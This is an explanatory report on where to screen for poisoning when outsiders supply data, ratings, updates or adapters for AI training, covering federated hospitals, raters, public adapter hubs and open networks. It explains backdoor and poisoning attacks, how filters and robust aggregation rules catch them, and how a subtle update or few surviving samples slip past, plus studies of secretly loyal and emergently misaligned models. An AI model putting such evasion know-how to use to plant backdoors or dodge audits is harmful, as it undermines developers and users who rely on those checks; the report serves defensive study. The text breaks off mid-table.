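# Where to put safety checks when outsiders help train an AI model

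## Who contributes to training and where contributions can be checked

Training an AI model means adjusting a large set of numbers, its weights, until its outputs fit the examples or judgements its developer provides. Developers often rely on contributors they do not control, such as hospitals, phone owners, paid workers, hobbyists and owners of spare graphics cards. These contributors supply data, ratings, computation, updates to a model or finished pieces of one. Any of them can send in something harmful, on purpose or by accident. A developer can check for it before training, when combining contributions, or in the finished model.

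Three cases show the range of outside contributions. Tölle, Garthe and colleagues trained a model on 8,104 heart scans from eight German university hospitals without any hospital handing over its images (*Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer*, 2025). A chatbot company pays contractors to read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A volunteer trains an open model further on a home computer and uploads the result to a public hub, where strangers download it.

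### Hospitals and devices

The German hospitals wanted a model that finds landmarks around the aortic valve, which doctors need to plan valve replacements. Privacy law makes it hard to pool patients' scans, so the consortium used federated learning, which keeps the scans at each site. A central server sends the current model to every site. Each site trains it for a while on its own scans and returns the changed weights. The server then averages the weights and starts the next round. In *FedMann*, a feasibility study with two sites, people carry out the same steps by hand, uploading files to a shared repository.

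The usual average gives each site a say in proportion to its data:

$$w^{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

Here $w_k$ stands for the weights that site $k$ returns, $n_k$ for its number of training samples, $n$ for the total over all $K$ sites, and $w^{t+1}$ for the model that starts the next round. *FEDI-CODE*, a dementia study with simulated sites, uses the same formula. The new model also equals the old one plus the weighted average of the updates, where an update is the weights a site returns minus the weights it received. Most checks in federated learning work on these updates.

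Contributors can gain influence by exaggerating how much data they have, because the server never sees the data and cannot check the reported amounts. Three hospitals with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 scans should get shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent, but if the smallest reports 10,000, its share rises to 53 percent. For this reason *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences in federated learning, gives every contributor the same weight, $1/K$. This removes the gain from exaggerating, but it also gives a clinic with forty badly labelled scans as much influence as a hospital with four thousand good ones.

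Federated learning with phones or other personal devices follows the same steps, but there are far more contributors and the server picks only a few each round. In one BackFed set-up, it picks 100 of 83,293 Reddit users per round, so a given user takes part about once in 830 rounds. That is too rare for the server to ever build up a track record for most users, as it could for eight hospitals.

### Paid raters

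In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), contributors supply judgements. The developer has the chatbot write two answers to a prompt and shows both to a rater, who picks one. The only record of the rater's work is the prompt, the two answers, the choice and the rater's identity.

The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, on many such records. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Training pushes the scores of preferred answers above those of rejected ones, usually using the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the gap between two scores into a probability that one answer is preferred to the other. In the last stage, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

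Raters influence the chatbot only through the reward model, which is trained on their ratings. A single odd rating has little effect among thousands, but if raters show a consistent fault, such as a preference for long and confident answers, the reward model learns it and applies it to prompts that no rater saw. The developer has everything the raters produced and can check a rating by giving the same pair of answers to a second rater. A hospital consortium cannot do this with scans that never leave the hospital.

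### Volunteers and public hubs

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. A volunteer starts from a base model whose weights a company has published. Changing all of those weights takes expensive hardware, so most volunteers use a method called LoRA to train an adapter, a small file of added weights. LoRA keeps each large matrix $W$ of the base model fixed and learns two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product the user adds to $W$: $W' = W + BA$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and an inner dimension (the rank) of 16, the volunteer trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Real adapters are often bigger. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026), which includes a census of public adapters, found a median rank of 64 for one base model with 32 billion parameters.

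The volunteer uploads the adapter and names the base model it belongs to. Another user may load the adapter on top of that base or merge the two. Merging permanently adds the product $BA$ to the base weights, sometimes together with other people's adapters. The user can then upload the merged model to the hub as a new item, and people who download it may not know what it was made from.

*The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) puts the number of adapters on the Hugging Face Hub, the largest such site, in the hundreds of thousands. For its experiments, the study collected 958 adapters for a single Llama model, all from users, after discarding files whose weights had shapes that didn't match the stated base model or values that were extremely large or undefined. Nobody commissioned these adapters, and there is no coordinator who could send them back.

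### Open networks

In open-network training, strangers supply the computation. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a 40-day run in which 330 contributor machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained Pluralis-8B, a language model with 8.6 billion parameters. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The system cuts the model into seven consecutive stages and gives each machine one stage. A separate program sends every batch of text through one machine per stage and back. A contributor in this run returned only the intermediate results and weights of a stage, never an update to the whole model.

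*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained under a different arrangement. Each participant needed at least eight data-centre GPUs, kept a full copy of the model, trained it for 30 steps on text the system assigned, and uploaded a compressed update. At least 70 participants took part. This arrangement resembles the hospital pipeline, except that anyone could join and the training text was not secret.

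### Three places for a check

Source screening means checking contributors or their data before anyone trains on the data. Aggregation screening means checking contributions, or giving some less weight, when combining them. An after-training audit means testing or inspecting a trained model or adapter before release or use.

Combining means different things in different settings. In federated learning and Covenant-72B, it means averaging updates. In RLHF, it means fitting one reward model to many people's choices, and on a hub, it means merging models.

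Other papers classify defences differently. Dao and colleagues separate defences that filter updates before averaging from those that change the averaging rule, as does *FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for detecting backdoors in federated learning. This report counts both kinds as aggregation screening, because in both the checker works from the updates of one round. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, divides threats and defences into those before, during and after fine-tuning. Under that scheme, a fault hidden in a base model belongs to the stage before fine-tuning, but the company that published the model would call it a failure of its after-training audit. Both descriptions are correct, and one inspection can be an audit for the company and source screening for the volunteer, because the volunteer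 starts from the model the company has finished.

The more important differences are in what the checker can see, which varies even among hospital projects. *Advancing Privacy-Preserving Health Care Analytics and Implementation of the Personal Health Train* (Choudhury, Volmer and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that linked 12 hospitals in eight countries to train a model that outlines lung tumours. Each hospital sends its weights separately to an isolated machine, which holds no patient data and averages the weights. Neither the researchers nor the central server can look at a single hospital's model, or even at the average, until training ends. The paper calls this machine a secure aggregation server, but "secure aggregation" more often means cryptography that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. The difference matters for checking because software on the isolated machine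 could still compare one hospital's weights with another's, which is impossible when only the sum is visible.

| Setting | At the source | When combining | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| German hospitals (Tölle and colleagues) | Coordinator: landmark positions, no scans. Hospital: its own scans | Each hospital's weights | Finished weights |
| Hospitals with an isolated server (Choudhury and colleagues) | Coordinator: identity of the site. Hospital: its own scans | Software: each hospital's weights. People: nothing | Finished weights |
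| Federated learning with cryptographic secure aggregation | Coordinator: no raw data. Contributor: its own data | Only the sum of the updates | Finished weights |
| Paid raters | Prompt, both answers, each choice, the rater's history | Each choice beside everyone else's | Reward model and chatbot, complete |
| Adapters on a public hub | The uploader's description; training data only if published | Each adapter's weights | Weights of the adapter or merged model |
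| Open network, full copies (Lidin and colleagues) | The assigned text, but not whether the participant used it | Each participant's update | Finished weights |
| Open network, one stage each (Avraham and colleagues) | The participant's software package | Readings from each machine, for its own stage | By design, no single party holds all the weights |

The assumptions that papers make about the combining column deserve the most suspicion. Dao and colleagues assume a trustworthy server that sees every update in the clear but has no clean data to test them on. That fits the first row well but does not fit the third, where a defence that needs to inspect individual updates cannot run, however well it scores in a benchmark.

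The source column also combines checks on contributors with checks on their data, which are easy to confuse. Choudhury and colleagues give each hospital's machine a digital token, and the isolated server accepts models only from holders of a valid one. Agora verifies the software package of every machine that tries to join. These measures check who is contributing or what program they are using, but not the data.

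### Four kinds of contributor

A malicious contributor may try to poison the model. Wang and Luan (2026), in their survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, describe poisoning as injecting malicious samples into training to cause targeted misbehaviour. In federated learning, the term also covers tampered updates. The attacker often aims to create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a particular trigger. The model works normally on all other inputs, so an ordinary accuracy test will not reveal the backdoor.

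Careless contributors are probably far more common than malicious ones. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) drew a shuffled sample of 80 adapters from searches on the Hugging Face Hub and found that 6 passed a basic audit. Most failures were unrelated to attacks. Of the adapters that loaded, 66 percent were made for a different base model from the one the study specified, and another 18 percent had weights so close to zero that they had almost no effect. The sample followed the hub's search ranking, so these figures describe what users find when searching, not the hub as a whole. Some of the mismatches may also be due to the search rather than the uploader.

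An honest contributor who fine-tunes on a dataset from the web can do everything properly and still pass on whatever someone else put in it. Li and colleagues note that research on fine-tuning attacks most often assumes an attacker who can slip samples into the training data but has no access to the model. Under that assumption, the person who runs the training may well be innocent.

The last kind of contributor is honest but unusual, such as a hospital with a different patient population or a rater whose values differ from those of most raters. Researchers call such differences among honest contributors heterogeneity. These differences are often the reason for using many contributors.

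The same check works differently on each of these four. The hospitals in Tölle and colleagues' study could not inspect one another's scans, but they could exchange the positions of the landmarks, which are arranged in much the same way in every patient. Plotting these positions revealed that someone had carelessly swapped the labels of two points on the membranous septum, a thin wall near the valve, which is easy to correct. The consortium also had annotators from the hospitals each label 20 scans from a public dataset. The plots showed that hospitals consistently differed in where they placed one of the valve's hinge points, despite a common written protocol. All the annotators had found the correct structure, so this was a difference of habit, and excluding a hospital because of it would have thrown away good data. A site with tampered images and plausible landmarks would have passed the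 check, whether or not the site had done the tampering itself. The consortium assumed that it had no dishonest members, which is reasonable for eight university hospitals that know each other but would not be for an open network.

The model's predictions showed no swapped points. Anyone who tested only the finished model would have missed the error, but they might also have had less reason to care about it.

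When a server compares updates, it is more likely to discard those from honest contributors with unusual data. Hu and colleagues describe this problem for an earlier defence with a fixed sensitivity. A high setting discards these honest updates, while a low one lets a subtle backdoor through. Hu and colleagues' own method resets the sensitivity every round according to how widely the updates scatter. But a wide scatter can come from a crude attack or from honest variety, as they acknowledge, and the server cannot tell which from the scatter alone.

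Checking raters presents a similar difficulty. A golden question, which is a rating task with a known answer hidden among ordinary tasks, exposes raters who click at random. But a malicious rater who wants to tilt the ratings on only one topic can answer it correctly. And if the "known" answer is really a matter of taste, the raters who fail will be those with unusual tastes.

One finding by Li and colleagues fits none of the four kinds. In their experiments, fine-tuning on entirely benign samples could weaken the safety training of chat models. Source screening would not catch this, because the contributor is honest and the data are harmless, so the finished model has to be tested.

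### Measuring what a check catches

The detection rate of a check, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of bad items that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of good items that it wrongly flags. Interpreting either rate requires the other and some idea of how rare bad items are. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 contributors are malicious and that a check has a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent. It flags 9 malicious contributors and about 50 honest ones, so roughly five out of six flagged contributors are honest.

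Both rates require knowing which items were bad. Experimenters know because they planted the bad items themselves, but operators of real systems usually don't know. In the Covenant-72B run, an average of 24.4 participants submitted an update each round, and the system used an average of 16.9 of those updates. The run allowed at most 20 contributions per round and deliberately kept more participants than that, so that a replacement was ready whenever someone dropped out. The gap between the two averages therefore doesn't mean that the system caught seven or eight bad updates per round.

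The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the trained model shows the behaviour the attacker intended. For a backdoor, the test inputs contain the trigger. The rate measures the damage an attack does, not how well a check works. It needs to be compared with the rate for a clean model, because a clean model will sometimes give the attacker's preferred answer by mistake.

These rates can refer to samples, updates, contributors or whole models, and a rate for one is a poor guide to the others. In the main BackFed experiments, the attacker controls 10 percent of the contributors and poisons 20 of the 64 samples in each of their training batches. That is 31 percent of the samples from each malicious contributor and, if all contributors hold equal amounts of data, about 3 percent of all samples. The attack success rate measures the behaviour of the one model that all the contributors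 trained.

Converting between units, such as from updates to contributors, takes assumptions that papers seldom state. In one BackFed set-up, the server picks 10 of 100 contributors per round and the attack lasts 300 rounds, so each contributor takes part about 30 times. If a check wrongly flags 5 percent of honest updates, and the flags fall at random, 79 percent of honest contributors will be flagged at least once. A server that only drops the flagged updates loses little, but one that expels contributors at the first flag would lose most of the honest ones. In practice, the flags will not fall at random, because a contributor with unusual data has the same unusual data each time it takes part.

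It is even harder to infer from the share of poisoned samples caught whether the trained model will have a backdoor. A filter that removes 95 percent of 1,000 poisoned samples leaves 50, which may or may not be enough to plant one. On a hub, the share of contributions an audit covers depends on whether adapters or downloads are counted. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* cites a snapshot of 156,438 adapter repositories in which the most popular tenth accounted for 94.2 percent of downloads. Auditing only that tenth would cover nearly all downloads but leave 90 percent of adapters unchecked.

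## Screening data before training

The argument for screening data before training is that poisoned documents are easier to find, remove and trace at that stage. A person or a program can read a document, compare it with others and notice what is wrong. The developer can then delete it, whereas after training its influence is spread across millions or billions of weights and nobody can simply cut it out. The developer also tends to know where the document came from, so one bad item can lead to the supplier and to everything else that supplier sent. If these claims hold, a developer with a limited budget for safety checks should spend most of it before training starts.

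The argument for screening data before training holds for some data. Most of the argument depends on whether the harm is visible, since nobody can delete or trace harmful data they have not found.

### What filters look for

The simplest filter divides each word's count in the suspect data by its count in data the developer trusts, then removes samples that contain words with an unusually high ratio. An attacker who uses a rare word as a trigger has to repeat it in many samples, which raises its ratio. Draganov, Dur and colleagues tested such a filter in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) on a published dataset whose poisoned samples contained an invented word. It removed every poisoned sample and no clean ones. On another poisoned dataset it caught nothing, presumably because no single word was unusual enough.

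A language model can instead screen samples by their meaning. In one version that Draganov and colleagues tested, the model reads 1,000 samples, lists any suspicious themes and then removes every sample in the dataset that matches one. It also caught all the samples with the invented word. It flagged 6 percent of the other samples, because some were harmful in their own right, and removed 7.8 percent of a dataset that contained no poison. A model given a full description of the attack caught all the samples that the word count had missed, but developers rarely have such a description.

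*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) offers the best support for the idea that harm is easier to see in data than in a model. It studied models trained to secretly favour one party. Five techniques for questioning the finished models detected the loyalty at most 3.3 percent of the time. A small language model that read the training data and rated each sample for concern did better. When 12.5 percent of the data was poisoned, five of the seven samples given the top rating were poisoned. When 3.1 percent was poisoned, one of the three samples with that rating was. These figures leave out poisoned samples that got lower ratings, so they are not detection rates, and the counts are very small. But even one correct flag may prompt a developer to look more closely.

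Other filters use internal representations instead of wording. These are the lists of numbers a neural network computes from an input on the way to an answer, and inputs that the network treats alike get similar numbers. Activation clustering uses these numbers to split the samples of each class into two groups, then discards the smaller group on the assumption that poisoned samples sit together. A related method, deep k-NN, removes an image if its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested activation clustering against four backdoors in image data. It cut the attack success rate of one from 91 to 4 percent but left the other three at 89 to 94 percent, about where they had started. The smaller group can also be made up of legitimate samples. In a set of hospital scans, for example, it could be the patients with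 a rare condition.

High-loss removal filters out training examples with a high loss. Loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce, and it measures how far the model's output is from the given label. A mislabelled example usually has a high loss because it contradicts the rest of the data. But backdoor samples often have a lower loss than clean ones early in training, because a trigger that always comes with the same answer is easy to learn. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested a filter that treats low early loss as suspicious. When the filter picked 100 supposedly clean images of one class from a dataset with switched labels, only 69 were clean, compared with 83 for a random pick.

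Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, searches for a way to divide the data so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. Clean samples resemble one another more than they resemble poisoned ones, so the poisoned samples should end up in the part where the model does badly. Meta-Sift was designed to find a small set of clean images, which is much easier than finding all the poisoned ones, and it did so without error under a wide range of attacks. When Han and colleagues used Meta-Sift's ranking to discard the 1,000 most suspicious of 50,000 images, they removed at most 105 of the 500 poisoned ones.

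### TraceGuard and SAGE

Two filters from autumn 2026 do considerably better. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that an attack using a small number of samples can change a model only if they all push it in the same direction. The samples must therefore have something in common, which should leave traces in the dataset even when each one looks normal.

TraceGuard screens pairs of images and texts using six measures, which it computes with ready-made networks without first training the model it protects. Several measures compare neighbours. Similar images should have similar texts, so a text is suspicious if it differs from the texts of similar images. Another measure counts how often a phrase recurs in the whole dataset, and another removes a phrase and checks whether the rest of the text then fits its neighbours better. No measure is conclusive, because innocent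 captions also repeat phrases. The filter therefore ranks all pairs in five ways, counts how many rankings place each pair in the top tenth, and looks for a cut-off that separates pairs with high counts from the rest. It then adjusts the selection, for instance by adding pairs that share a suspicious phrase. The user does not need to guess how much of the data is poisoned.

In 19 tests with different attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4 percent of the poisoned pairs and 5.4 percent of the clean ones. The next-best filter removed 46.9 percent of the poisoned pairs and 23.0 percent of the clean ones. After training on the filtered data, the attack's measured success was at most 1 percent in 13 of the 19 tests, although in one of those the attack had hardly worked to begin with.

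These averages come from attacks at the strength their inventors chose. When Li, Xiao and colleagues varied the amount of poisoned data in one of the attacks, TraceGuard missed the attack at all four levels they tried below 5 percent. An attacker who knew how the filter worked could also lower its detection rate, though this sometimes weakened the attack.

SAGE is a filter that compares the data with examples someone has already verified. Most such filters need between 100 and 10,000 clean examples, and a few poisoned ones among them can ruin the result. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, SAGE needs only 22 examples: two clean images from each class and two images confirmed to be poisoned.

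A network trained on a separate image collection measures how similar each image $i$ is to each verified image $j$. The image then gets a score between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity, $g_j$ is 1 for a verified poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and $\tau$ sets how much more the closest images count. The filter removes every image with a score of at least 0.5. An image equally similar to all 22 would score 2/22, or about 0.09, and stay. The filter removes an image only if it resembles the two poisoned images so closely that they outweigh the twenty clean ones.

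Han and colleagues simulated an attacker who wanted the model to misclassify one particular picture. They poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 images by slightly changing the pixels and left the labels correct. In all nine set-ups, the SAGE filter found at least 480 of the 500, and the attack then succeeded in at most one trial out of 20. The filter removed between 769 and 995 images in total, on average. Of the removed images, 35 to 51 percent were clean, and the paper reports this share as its false positives. The usual false-positive rate, which is the share of clean images that were removed, works out at about 1 percent or less.

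SAGE found a smaller share of the poisoned images on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, catching 126 of 250. It reduced the attack success rate of the four backdoors from the activation-clustering test to between 13 and 46 percent.

The bigger reservation is that the two poisoned examples came from the same attack as the images SAGE had to find, so somebody must already have discovered that attack and confirmed two of its poisoned images. Han and colleagues suggest that forensic work or expert inspection could supply these examples. SAGE is therefore good for cleaning up after an attack has been discovered, but it offers much less protection against one nobody has noticed.

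### What inspectors and filters miss

Expert inspection is slow and may also be unreliable. Zeng and colleagues found that professional inspectors missed over 86 percent of some poisons. They made 16 datasets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. In each dataset, they poisoned 10 percent of the images using a different attack. They hired 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies, assigned three to each dataset, and asked them whether each image was clean and matched its label. Han and colleagues cite the finding to explain why they use so few verified examples.

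The 86 percent miss rate applies only to the five datasets in which the attacker had altered pixels and left the labels correct. Three people inspected each dataset, so the figure comes from 15 inspectors. They did barely better than chance, since someone who flagged a tenth of the images at random would miss 90 percent of the poison. Inspectors did far better when labels were wrong, missing about 8 percent of the poison when the attacker had changed only the labels and 11 percent when both labels and images had been changed. They also flagged 9 percent of the clean images.

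People readily notice a cat labelled as a dog but not a faint pattern in the pixels, at least in pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Zeng and colleagues used only one image collection and did not determine how resolution affects the result. The result can't be applied to text, where a poisoned sample may contain a phrase that any reader would find odd.

Text can also be harmful without containing any odd phrases. Draganov and colleagues found that no filter they measured caught more than 6 percent of one kind of poison. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, meaning it acts against its developer's intentions. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) report in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* that even ordinary-looking refusals to answer can bias a model and escape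 existing defences.

One option is to filter data by its predicted effect on the model. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) gave a language-model filter forecasts of the misbehaviour that the UltraChat dataset was likely to cause. UltraChat had already passed OpenAI's moderation for fine-tuning data. In tests on four models, training on the filtered data often led to less misalignment than training on all of it, so the moderation had apparently let harmful samples through. But filtering did not consistently beat deleting the same number of samples at random, so part of the benefit may come simply from training on less of this data.

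### Why a 95 percent detection rate may be too low

Screening that catches a high share of poisoned documents can still miss enough for an attack to work, because the damage from some attacks depends on how many poisoned documents remain, not on their share of the training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents made up 0.00016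 percent of the training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same in fine-tuning. They trained an existing chat model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Even when they raised the number of clean samples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack success rate still depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples.

If someone slips 5,000 poisoned documents into a training set and a filter catches 95 percent of them, 250 remain, which was enough to create a backdoor in these experiments. To leave fewer than 100, the number that failed to create one, the filter would have to catch more than 98 percent. In general, if $N$ poisoned documents go in and $T$ are enough for a backdoor, the filter must catch a fraction greater than $1 - T/N$. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the same target of 100, it must catch more than 99.8 percent.

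The filter still helps, because it raises the number of documents the attacker needs from 250 to 5,000. That many are harder to supply, and easier to notice if they come from one place. The calculation also assumes that the documents that get past the filter are as effective as the others, but they could be more or less effective. Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that normally follows.

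A high detection rate did not help against one attack in the TraceGuard tests. The filter removed 91 percent of the poisoned pairs, but the trained model still showed the attacker's intended behaviour 94 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent with no filter. In a separate control, Li, Xiao and colleagues removed only the pairs the filter had detected, which left the rate at 79 percent. Removing all the poisoned pairs reduced it to 1.6 percent, so the few the filter missed were enough for the attack to work.

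A filter can sometimes reduce an attack's success even when it misses much of the poisoned data. On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE missed half of the poisoned images, yet the attack succeeded in 2 of 20 trials, down from 6 of 20. Twenty trials are too few for a firm conclusion, but Han and colleagues suggest that this attack needs most of its poisoned images to survive filtering. Anyone choosing a filter should ask for the attack success rate after training as well as the detection rate.

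Some poisoning attacks depend on the share of the data that is poisoned rather than the number of poisoned samples. In the kind that Draganov and colleagues studied, 2,000 poisoned samples in a dataset of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000. Developers can also defend against such attacks by limiting how much of the data any one contributor supplies, which doesn't require them to recognise bad samples. This limit does little against an attack that needs only 250 documents.

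### What removal costs

Deleting a sample is easy, and finding it can be quick. SAGE goes through 50,000 images in four minutes, after a one-time half hour of training its similarity network. Undoing the harm later is less certain. When Souly and colleagues continued training some of their poisoned models on clean text only, the backdoors faded slowly and at different speeds, for reasons the researchers could not establish.

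Some filters, however, need a model that has already learned from the suspect data, so they are not really checks before training. In the tests by Zeng and colleagues, training that model took an hour and a half on one graphics card, and one filter then needed another five and a half hours. This is practical for small images, but it could mean training a large language model twice.

The larger drawback of filtering is usually that it removes clean data along with the bad. TraceGuard removed 5 to 10 percent of clean, single-source datasets. When the data came from several sources, it removed 20 percent. The filter looks for groups of samples that differ from the rest, and mixing sources creates such groups even without an attack. Li, Xiao and colleagues point out that removing more of some kinds of data than others can also change the make-up of what remains.

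Discarding data matters less when the developer can easily replace it. A company that trains on web pages can lose 5 percent of them with little harm, but a hospital consortium might lose scans of the patients it set out to include. In the SAGE comparison, a filter called FLARE cut the success rate of all four backdoors to about 10 percent or less, but it discarded so much data that the model's accuracy on ordinary images fell from about 95 percent to between 46 and 55 percent.

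### From bad data to its supplier

Tracing works best when the developer pays for the data and keeps records. If the developer labels each sample with the contractor who sent it, one confirmed case of poisoning justifies checking everything else from that contractor. This can catch samples that no filter would have flagged, and it may be the strongest practical reason to check at the source.

The recorded source of web data is often just an address, and the owner of that address can change. Han and colleagues cite earlier work showing that someone could have controlled 0.01 percent of a dataset of 400 million images by buying expired domains still listed in the dataset. The list of addresses would have stayed the same. An investigator who followed it would have found the domain's new owner, but the person who originally posted the images would have done nothing wrong.

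Tracing a flagged sample can also lead to an honest contributor who collected the data from other people. Even when it leads to the right person, the flag is weak evidence against them, because a filter with false positives will flag some samples from almost every honest contributor who supplies many. Li, Xiao and colleagues warn against treating the removal of a sample as proof of bad intent. It would be fairer to compare what share of each contributor's samples is flagged and then have someone read the samples.

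Data attribution is another way to trace a model's behaviour back to the training examples that caused it, by estimating how much each example contributed. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) applied it to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave much more widely. The technique could find the examples that increased the misalignment and estimate their relative influence, so tracing is possible even when the samples looked harmless at first. It also weakens the case for checking data first, because the evidence appears only after a model has learned from the data, and it identifies a sample, which the developer can connect to a person only if the records exist.

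### Data that only the client can see

In federated learning, the developer cannot run these filters because the data stay with the contributors, usually called clients, so the clients have to screen their own data. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this for organisations that fine-tune a language model together. It assumes that all the organisations are honest and that the poison comes from people whose data the organisations collect, such as chatbot users.

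Clients that screen their data alone do badly because each has too few samples to reveal a pattern. Zhao and colleagues had ten clients separately run a clustering filter designed for pooled data. It caught between 47 and 79 percent of the poisoned samples, and the attack success rate stayed between 22 and 92 percent. The problem is worse for a client with more poisoned than clean data, because its largest cluster is the poisoned data.

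ProtegoFed lets clients screen their data together without exchanging samples. Before training, each client calculates how each of its samples would change a small part of the model. It converts these changes into frequencies, because backdoors tend to show up in the low frequencies. It then groups the samples and sends the server only the average of the largest group. The server groups the averages from all clients, discards the outliers, and returns the average of the rest, which represents clean data. Each client then adds this average to its own samples, groups them again, and keeps only the group that contains the average.

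With 25 clients and 10 percent of each client's data poisoned, the method found 92 to 100 percent of the poisoned samples. The attack success rate was zero in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack. Cleaning took about 13 seconds per client, or 1 percent of the training time, and training on the smaller dataset saved more time than that. On data without poison, the model lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

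The exchange between clients matters most when poisoned data is spread unevenly among them. In one test, 60 percent of the clients held mostly poisoned data, from two attackers with different aims. The clients found 11 percent of the poisoned data without the server's average and 99 percent with it. The method fails if most of the data on all clients is poisoned.

All this depends on the clients doing what they are asked. The server receives one average per client, which doesn't show whether the client removed anything or whether the average describes the data the client will train on. A client-run check therefore protects an honest organisation from its own suppliers, but doesn't protect the other organisations if one of them is dishonest.

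Zhao and colleagues also tested dishonest clients, which skipped the cleaning, sent the server a false average and trained on poisoned data. When 40 percent of the clients were dishonest, the honest ones still found 99.5 percent of the poison in their own data, but the final model showed the attacker's behaviour 40 percent of the time.

The attack success rate fell to zero when the server also ran FreqFed, a filter that inspects the clients' updates. In the earlier tests with honest clients, FreqFed alone left the rate above 90 percent in 13 of the 16 combinations, because every client's data contained some poison and no update stood out.

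Verifying the clients' software, as the open network Agora does, could help if the same program both cleaned the data and trained the model. A dishonest client could still give that program poisoned data chosen to pass the filter. Combining screening with FreqFed requires a server that can see each client's update, which cryptographic secure aggregation is designed to prevent.

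## Screening model updates when they are combined

The dishonest clients in Zhao and colleagues' tests could skip the data filter because it ran on their own machines. But a client can change the shared model only by sending an update to the server, which combines the updates from all clients. Checking updates at that step covers every contributor, including those whose data nobody else is allowed to see.

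The argument for screening updates as they are combined also assumes that honest updates resemble each other. In each round, all clients start from the same model and train it for the same task, so their updates should point in roughly the same direction. A server can therefore look for updates that stand out without knowing the attack's goal, and drop them before they affect the model.

Heterogeneity among honest clients weakens this second claim, and secure aggregation can defeat the first by hiding individual updates from the server.

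### Rules that limit outliers

If five clients send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.3 and 10 for a single weight, the average is 2.86, more than twice the highest of the first four values. Robust aggregation combines updates using a rule that limits the influence of outliers like the 10.

The median is the middle value, here 1.1. In a real model, the server takes the median of each weight separately, so the result usually doesn't match any single client's update. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. Dropping one value at each end here gives 1.13.

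Krum compares whole updates. It gives each update $u_i$ a score:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2$$

Here $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates closest to $u_i$, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ is the number of attackers the server assumes. With five clients and one assumed attacker, each score is the sum of the squared distances to the two nearest updates. The update of 1.0 scores $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$. The updates of 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.05 each, 1.3 scores 0.13, and 10 scores about 155. Krum uses the update with the lowest score, 1.0, and discards the other four, even though three of them are honest. A variant called Multi-Krum keeps several low-scoring updates and averages them.

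Norm clipping shrinks any update longer than a set limit to that limit. With a limit of 1.5, the update of 10 becomes 1.5 and the average becomes 1.16. The server doesn't have to identify malicious participants, and every participant's update still counts toward the average.

FLTrust needs a small clean dataset on the server. The server trains on it to produce its own update, then gives each client a trust score based on how closely the direction of the client's update matches the server's. It also rescales every client's update to the length of the server's. In the example with a single model weight, direction is only a plus or minus sign, so all five clients would get the same trust score and the update of 10 would lose its advantage in size. A hospital consortium may have no right to keep clean data on a central server, and Dao and colleagues consider this requirement unrealistic.

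Clustering groups similar updates and keeps the largest group. In the example, the four values between 0.9 and 1.3 form a group and 10 is left out. FLAME, a frequently tested defence, clusters the updates by direction, clips the ones it keeps and adds random noise to weaken any remaining backdoor.

### A harmful update that passes and an honest one that fails

A more careful attacker would send 1.25 instead of 10. A backdoor may need only small changes to many weights, and 1.25 is within the range of the honest clients' updates. Its Krum score is 0.025, the second lowest of the five. If Multi-Krum drops only the update with the highest score, it drops an honest client's 0.9 and keeps the attacker's 1.25.

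Now suppose the fifth client is an honest hospital that mainly treats children, and its scans lead to an update of 3. Multi-Krum would discard this update because its Krum score is 6.5, about fifty times the next highest. Clustering would also discard it.

| Fifth update | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum | Clipping at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
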